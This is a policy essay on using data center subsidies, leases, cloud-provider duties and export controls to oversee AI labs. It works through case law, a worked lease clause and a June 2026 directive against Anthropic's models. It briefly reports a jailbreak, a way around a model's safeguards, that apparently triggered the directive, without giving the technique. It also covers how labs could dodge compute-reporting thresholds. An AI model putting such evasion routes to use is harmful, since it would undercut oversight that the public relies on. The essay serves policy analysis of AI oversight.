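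Private recipients have free-speech rights. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013) involved groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress barred them from using the money to promote prostitution and required them to adopt a policy opposing it. The groups challenged only the policy requirement, partly because they feared it would hinder their work with prostitutes to prevent HIV.

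The Court struck it down because the government can choose which activities to fund but can't use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. The condition did this, since a group couldn't profess the government's view while spending federal money and then contradict it on its own time. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case, *Rust v. Sullivan*, where it had allowed a ban on abortion advocacy in federally funded family-planning projects because the organizations could still advocate abortion elsewhere.

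The court admitted that the line is "hardly clear", but the outcome seems fairly predictable for some AI conditions. A condition that a lab endorse the government's AI policy would probably fail. A condition that dictated the political views expressed by all of a lab's models, including those it trained without support, might also fail. A rule on guarding the computers at a subsidized site mainly governs conduct and should be much easier to defend. Requiring a lab to publish a report compels some speech, so a court might look more closely at what the report must contain.

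The free-speech limits still apply when the government gives support through tax breaks. The Court treated a tax exemption as having much the same effect as a cash grant in a 1983 case, which it later discussed in *Alliance for Open Society*. The First Amendment also applies to states and counties, so it would limit the terms of a Texas registration or a county abatement. The *Dole* limits wouldn't apply to those terms, because they concern federal money offered to states. State law, however, may restrict what a county can ask for.

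### How well the older cases fit AI labs

In federal purchasing, duties pass from the company that pays to the company that is paid. A defense contractor, for example, can insist on a clause as a condition of its subcontractor's work. In a data center lease, the landlord would have to bind the lab that pays it. TeraWulf relies on Anthropic's rent at Hawesville, so it would hesitate to demand a term that Anthropic strongly disliked. Airports also collect rent from the companies that Marshall wanted them to bind, but an airline that wants to serve Chicago has to use an airport near Chicago, while a lab can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and chips.

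The shortage of powered sites gives landlords more bargaining power for now. A statewide or national condition would also be harder to avoid, because a lab couldn't escape it by moving to the next county.

A second difficulty is that New York's order was written for tenants, and many labs aren't tenants. OpenAI gets its computing at Abilene from Oracle, so a clause in Crusoe's lease would bind Oracle but not OpenAI. The purchasing clauses solve this by requiring each company to repeat them in its subcontracts. A data center clause could require Oracle to repeat the duty in its cloud contracts, perhaps only for customers that reserve a large share of a site. Without a threshold, the duty could apply to every small business that rents a few servers.

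A shop assistant's work is easy to tie to one building, but a lab may train a model at several sites, test it at another and sell access from dozens more. If a duty covers only the work at a subsidized site, the lab can move the work it wants to keep private to another site. A duty on the whole company would prevent that, and the CHIPS Act shows that Congress can make a grant for a factory in Arizona depend on what the company builds in China. But a wider duty is more likely to affect speech outside the program, which would leave it open to challenge under *Alliance for Open Society*.

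Existing contracts are another obstacle. New York applied its order to new projects, and the department adds the defense certification rules to contracts as it awards or renews them. Anthropic's lease at Hawesville lasts into the late 2040s. If TeraWulf accepted new public support in 2027 that came with a condition for its tenants, it would need Anthropic's consent to add that condition to the lease, unless the lease already allowed such changes.

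A lab can also turn down the support, as Grove City College did. The Texas exemption is valuable enough that Anthropic might well accept a reporting duty that costs a few million dollars a year. But if a condition could delay a major model by several months, Anthropic would probably give up the registration and pay the tax. Airlines can't avoid the Air Carrier Access Act this way, because it applies to them whether or not anyone subsidizes them.

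The older duties were also easier to check than many that people would want to impose on AI. An investigator can compare a payslip with the legal minimum, but experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. The 72-hour reporting rule for defense contractors may be the easiest one to copy, since it is simple to check whether a lab reported a breach on time, though someone would still have to discover the breaches it didn't report.

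## Attempts and proposals to bind AI labs through their suppliers

American governments ask data center developers for many things, but almost never for anything about the AI models inside. The clearest exception, a federal order from January 2025, lasted six months, and there is no public record of any company signing a lease under it.

### What governments ask for now

The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) is a guide for local officials from a nonprofit policy group. It covers 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 12 state actions and ten agreements between local governments and developers. (The Federation of American Scientists' web summary gives the number of agreements as eight, but the guide names and compares ten.) The group sorted the terms of the agreements into 15 subjects, including these:

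| Subject | Agreements that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Taxes | 9 |
| Payments to the community | 8 |
| Jobs | 7 |
| Energy | 6 |
| Water | 6 |
| Noise | 5 |

The other nine subjects include lighting, electronic waste and mortgages. The group has no heading for AI models, and its summaries of the ten agreements list no terms about them.

Some of the agreements mention clean energy or jobs without requiring them. Clean energy is optional in DeKalb, Illinois, and the job figures in Pima County, Arizona, are projections. The Federation concludes that none of the agreements has binding job requirements. That seems too harsh, because the Federation itself reports that the developer in Warrenton, Missouri, must pay more if it creates fewer than 35 jobs in either of two phases.

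The Federation's summaries may also be incomplete. The St. Louis entry omits the city's limits on what tenants may do there, so the absence of AI models from the summaries is good evidence but not proof.

Leasing terms may matter most for labs. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer needs the city's written consent to transfer the project but not to lease part of it. Festus, Missouri, allows leases and subleases as long as the original companies keep their promises. Cities with terms like these have little say over which lab moves in.

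State measures have similar priorities. Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end data center tax incentives or tie them to energy use, water use and construction practices. Idaho now requires a "no harm test" to protect other ratepayers before a utility serves a very large new customer, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). In July, New York's governor stopped new data centers above 50 megawatts for a year while agencies write rules on utility bills, the environment and the grid, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. None of the state measures in these reviews makes support depend on AI safety, though the reviews don't cover every bill.

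Critics of the industry haven't asked for such terms either, at least in their advice on subsidies. The AI Now Institute is a research group that opposes much of the data center boom. Its *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, part of a policy guide, recommends short abatements of no more than 50%, protection for school taxes, good labor standards and yearly disclosure of who gets what, but makes no recommendations about models.

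AI Now would prefer to end the subsidies, which would also remove the chance to attach conditions to them. Several states are moving toward ending theirs. Arizona has paused its sales-tax exemption until June 2029, Illinois paused its incentives in July 2026, and Governor Greg Abbott wants Texas to repeal its exemption in 2027, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

Some members of Congress have linked data centers with AI safety, but not through subsidy terms. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would restrict new construction. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package would require government access to frontier models before release and create a new tax and disclosure regime, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

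### The federal order that covered AI models

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before leaving office. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land and lease them to companies for frontier AI data centers. As far as the law allowed, the leases or related contracts had to include several terms about AI:

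- **Security:** Companies had to follow federal standards for protecting equipment, data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model.
- **Evaluation:** The data center's owners or operators had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, run or stored at the site.
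- **National security:** Owners or operators had to work with the government on regular assessments of models developed there. Where appropriate, they also had to offer the government access to the models on terms at least as good as market rates.

The security term was the strongest, because the Defense Department was also to write regulations, with penalties, on protecting the computing hardware. The evaluation term was much weaker. It required cooperation with research but set no standard for a model to meet and gave the institute no power to delay a release.

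It is also unclear whether the evaluation term would have bound a lab that rented. The order let one company own a site, another operate it and others work there under contract. If Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI had copied their Abilene arrangement on federal land, Crusoe and Oracle would have been the obvious signers of the memorandum. It would have covered OpenAI's models because they ran at the site, but Oracle couldn't have handed them over for testing unless its contract with OpenAI allowed it.

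The departments could have solved this by making the lab sign too. They would probably have known which lab it was, because they could require applicants to describe the training work planned for the site, including their partners' work.

The order offered companies land and faster permits rather than money. Companies had to pay fair market value for the land, cover all the costs and bring enough new clean power to run the data center. The government evidently thought companies would accept conditions on their models in exchange for a site they could build on quickly. That may have been right, since sites with power were so scarce, but the order didn't last long enough to test it.

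President Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the departments' deadline to finish the lease framework. The order that replaced it called for loans, grants and tax incentives for large data center projects but did not include the terms on model evaluation.

### The case for using cloud providers

A year before Biden's order, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making the companies that supply computing responsible for some oversight of the labs. It compared these companies to banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions.

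Under one proposal, a computing provider would secure its data centers against theft, keep records of how much computing each customer uses, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules. A few providers serve most of the labs, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with.

How well this works depends on what a provider can see. The first five rows of the table follow Heim and colleagues' analysis, and the last row is an inference from it.

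| Question about a lab | Can its cloud provider tell? | How could the lab hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Usually, from account and payment records | False details or a front company |
| How many chips did it use, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records | Very difficult within one provider |
| Was it training a model or serving users? | Probably, from power use and network traffic | Changing how the work runs, probably at some cost in speed |
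| What code and data did it use? | Not normally | It doesn't need to |
| Did it run a particular safety test? | Not without seeing code and data | It doesn't need to |
| Did managers act on the results? | No | It doesn't need to |

The provider can use its billing records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical lab, rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips can do at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 order on AI required labs to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The provider would therefore know that Tern could have exceeded that threshold, but not whether it had used the chips to train one model or eight that each stayed just below the threshold.

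A provider would have to classify the work to tell these apart. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using technical records from a research cluster. They warn that commercial systems are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50, and each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

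The researchers wanted these duties imposed by law rather than as a condition of a subsidy. A lab then couldn't escape them by moving to an unsubsidized site, though it could still move abroad or divide its work among providers. In January 2024, the US government had proposed a narrower version that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Trump revoked the 2023 order behind much of that effort before the rule was final, and the rule wouldn't have covered American labs anyway.

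Later critics have criticized using computing as a measure of danger. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Labs can structure their work to stay under a threshold, better algorithms need less computing for the same result, and further training can make a finished model much more capable at little cost. The article recommends using computing only to decide which models need a closer look, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and incident reports. This is compatible with Heim and colleagues' proposal, which they meant as a supplement to rules on the labs themselves.

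Changes in how labs get computing power are probably a bigger problem. When Anthropic leases a building and installs its own chips, there may be no separate cloud provider to keep usage records. The landlord may know little beyond how much electricity the building uses. Some researchers have classified computing jobs from power use alone, but a landlord would need considerable skill to do this against a frontier lab's wishes.

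Providers also have mixed motives. Google would have to police a customer that has promised it at least $121 billion and whose models compete with its own. It might be too lenient because of the money or too strict because of the competition.

### One clause followed through the chain

To see how a subsidy condition might work, return to Corliss, the hypothetical landlord that saves $10 million a year in property tax for ten years and rents its data center to Tern. Suppose the state had included this clause from the start:

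*The landlord keeps its tax relief only if it leases the site to labs that publish a safety framework and let an approved outside tester examine their most capable models before release.*

A safety framework is a document in which a lab explains how it will check its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Requiring labs to publish one might add little, because a California law signed in September 2025 already requires the largest developers to do so, but the clause's testing requirement would go further.

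In the fourth year, Tern releases a model without letting the tester see it. The table shows what happens next, using terms from agreements that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed.

| Step | What happens to Corliss and Tern | Where a similar term exists |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Corliss must certify each year that Tern has complied | Cedar Rapids, for jobs and wages |
| Audit | State officials may inspect once a year, with an escort | El Paso, Texas |
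| Notice of breach | Corliss gets 60 days to correct the problem | Cedar Rapids and Frederick County, Maryland |
| Lender's turn | Corliss's bank gets another 120 days | DeKalb, which gives lenders 120 days |
| Penalty | The state ends the relief and recovers this year's and the previous two years' | Marysville, Ohio, if a data center stops operating for over a year |

The first difficulty is that Corliss can't tell whether Tern has complied. Corliss owns a building, and neither it nor an escorted inspector would learn much about a model by walking through the server halls, so it would have to rely on a letter from Tern. A better clause would have the tester report directly to the state, and would list which models need testing and what the tester must be able to do.

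If Tern refuses to cooperate after the notice, Corliss has to choose between its tax relief and its tenant. If it keeps Tern, the state would recover $30 million for the second, third and fourth years, and Corliss would lose another $60 million over the remaining six. Evicting Tern would save that $90 million, but if Tern pays, for example, $100 million a year in rent, Corliss would lose more than it saved if the building stood empty for longer than about 11 months.

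The threat of eviction is therefore more believable when data centers are scarce. TeraWulf found a tenant for Hawesville within five months of acquiring the site, and a landlord that expected to replace its tenant that quickly could risk enforcing the clause. In a weaker market, Corliss would probably keep Tern and pay.

But Corliss can evict Tern only if the lease allows it. Tern would resist a term that let its landlord shut off its computers over a disagreement about testing. It might agree instead to compensate Corliss for any lost relief. Tern would then bear the penalty it caused, but the penalty would be small. If Tern had revenue of $20 billion a year, it would take in $90 million in less than two days.

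Corliss's lenders would object too. At 10% interest, ten years of relief at $10 million a year is worth about $61 million today, and a bank may have counted on it when deciding how much to lend. The bank wouldn't want the relief to depend on how a tenant tests its software. It would also worry about having fewer possible tenants if it had to take over the building.

Lenders have won protection from other local terms. El Paso's agreement places no obligations on them, and DeKalb must negotiate a new agreement with the main lender in good faith if the developer goes bankrupt. Frederick County got a better deal, which requires lenders with the power to sell the property to rank their claims below the county's. So a government can resist the lenders, though it may have to offer the developer more in return.

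With the notice period and the lender's extra time, the state would wait 180 days before imposing any penalty, and Tern's untested model would have been on sale throughout.

### How a lab could avoid the clause

The example clause applies to Tern because it is the tenant, whatever it does at the site, so Tern couldn't avoid it just by training its riskiest model elsewhere. A lab could more easily escape a clause limited to work at the site, especially if it had 90-day exit terms like those in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX.

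Tern could still rent through a neocloud or an affiliate that has no frontier models to test. To prevent this, the state would have to define "tenant" to include the renter's corporate group, as the CHIPS Act does for grant recipients, and any customer that reserves more than, say, a tenth of the site's capacity.

States already set some conditions for data center tenants. Arizona, for example, sets a minimum power use of 500 kilowatts for at least two years, according to the Compute Law Blog. Power use is much easier to check than compliance with a testing requirement.

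Tern might also choose an unsubsidized site, if it could find one with power. By the earlier estimate, giving up the whole Texas sales-tax exemption would add only about 2.7% to the yearly price of computing, which limits how demanding any one state's clause can be.

Support that states have already granted is harder to change. Texas has registered 126 large projects, each with a 20-year tax exemption. The legislature could probably change the terms of an exemption more easily than those of a signed contract, though companies might sue. In DeKalb, city rules passed after the project's approval don't apply unless the developer accepts them. In Frederick County, a new law that limits the project can put the county in breach.

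One possible solution is to attach the clause to future purchases. Labs and clouds replace their chips every few years, so a state could leave past tax savings alone and require compliance for the next round of tax-free servers. For new agreements, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments grant incentives only if they can renegotiate after five years. It recommends this because property values and jobs are uncertain, but the same right would let a government add terms about AI.

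Federal law could also block a state's clause. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory federal audits of the largest developers. A state's rule might be blocked even if the state calls it a subsidy condition. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that stopped employers from using state grants to influence union organizing, because federal labor law preempted it.

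A simpler design would make the lab the recipient of the public support. Anthropic is the registered occupant at three Texas projects, so Texas could require outside testing as a condition of that registration and, if Anthropic refused, revoke only Anthropic's registration. The landlord and its lenders would keep their own tax relief. But this would work only for labs that register, and Anthropic could still give up the exemption to avoid the testing.

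### The direct route in June 2026

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could act against a lab without involving a landlord or a cloud provider. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those it employed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

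Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. On June 30 it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026).

The government had apparently acted on a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique it was shown had found only a few minor, known software flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

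According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers of computing. If so, a supplier helped the government oversee a lab, but it did so by testing the lab's product, which doesn't require access to a customer's records.

The directive also affected OpenAI, which two weeks later, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, although Trump's June 2 order said it created no licensing requirement. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but hadn't published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many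 Open Questions* (2026).

### Arguments for and against each route

The direct order worked much faster than a subsidy condition could. Anthropic withdrew its models within hours, while Corliss and its bank would have had 180 days under such a condition. The order also covered the models wherever they ran, and Anthropic couldn't avoid it by turning down a tax break.

The fast process gave the company few protections. Transformer's article calls the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. It also criticizes the government for using export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and for acting after customers had begun to rely on the models. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so critics could reasonably suspect retaliation.

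Export controls are also an awkward tool for making AI safer. They restrict who may receive a technology, and only the federal government can use them. The government could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners and then negotiate for safeguards, but the directive didn't create a general duty to test models. It also depended on Anthropic controlling access to its models. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

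A new law could keep the speed and add rules about when the government may act. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

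The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A lab under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and notify users (U.S. House, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). These duties would apply whether the lab owned or rented its computers.

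The main argument for subsidy conditions is that governments can use them without waiting for Congress. A state legislature could pass the Corliss clause next year, and its terms would be public and known to a company before it accepted the money. The condition might also survive a change of president, which Biden's order did not. However, it would give officials little leverage over a lab that has enough money to refuse, and they would be relying on a landlord to enforce a rule it can't check.

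Duties on cloud providers would be more useful for checking facts than for changing a lab's behavior. A provider can report how much computing Tern used but can't tell whether Tern's safety tests were any good. The provider can cut off Tern's account, but that would interrupt service for every customer who depends on Tern's models, so a regulator would rarely want that.

Congress could require AI labs to report every large training run and cloud providers to report the chips and hours they supply to each lab. If Tern's provider reported enough computing to train a frontier model and Tern reported nothing, an official would have good reason to investigate. If Tern leased and ran its own site, the official would have only the electricity bill to compare with Tern's reports.
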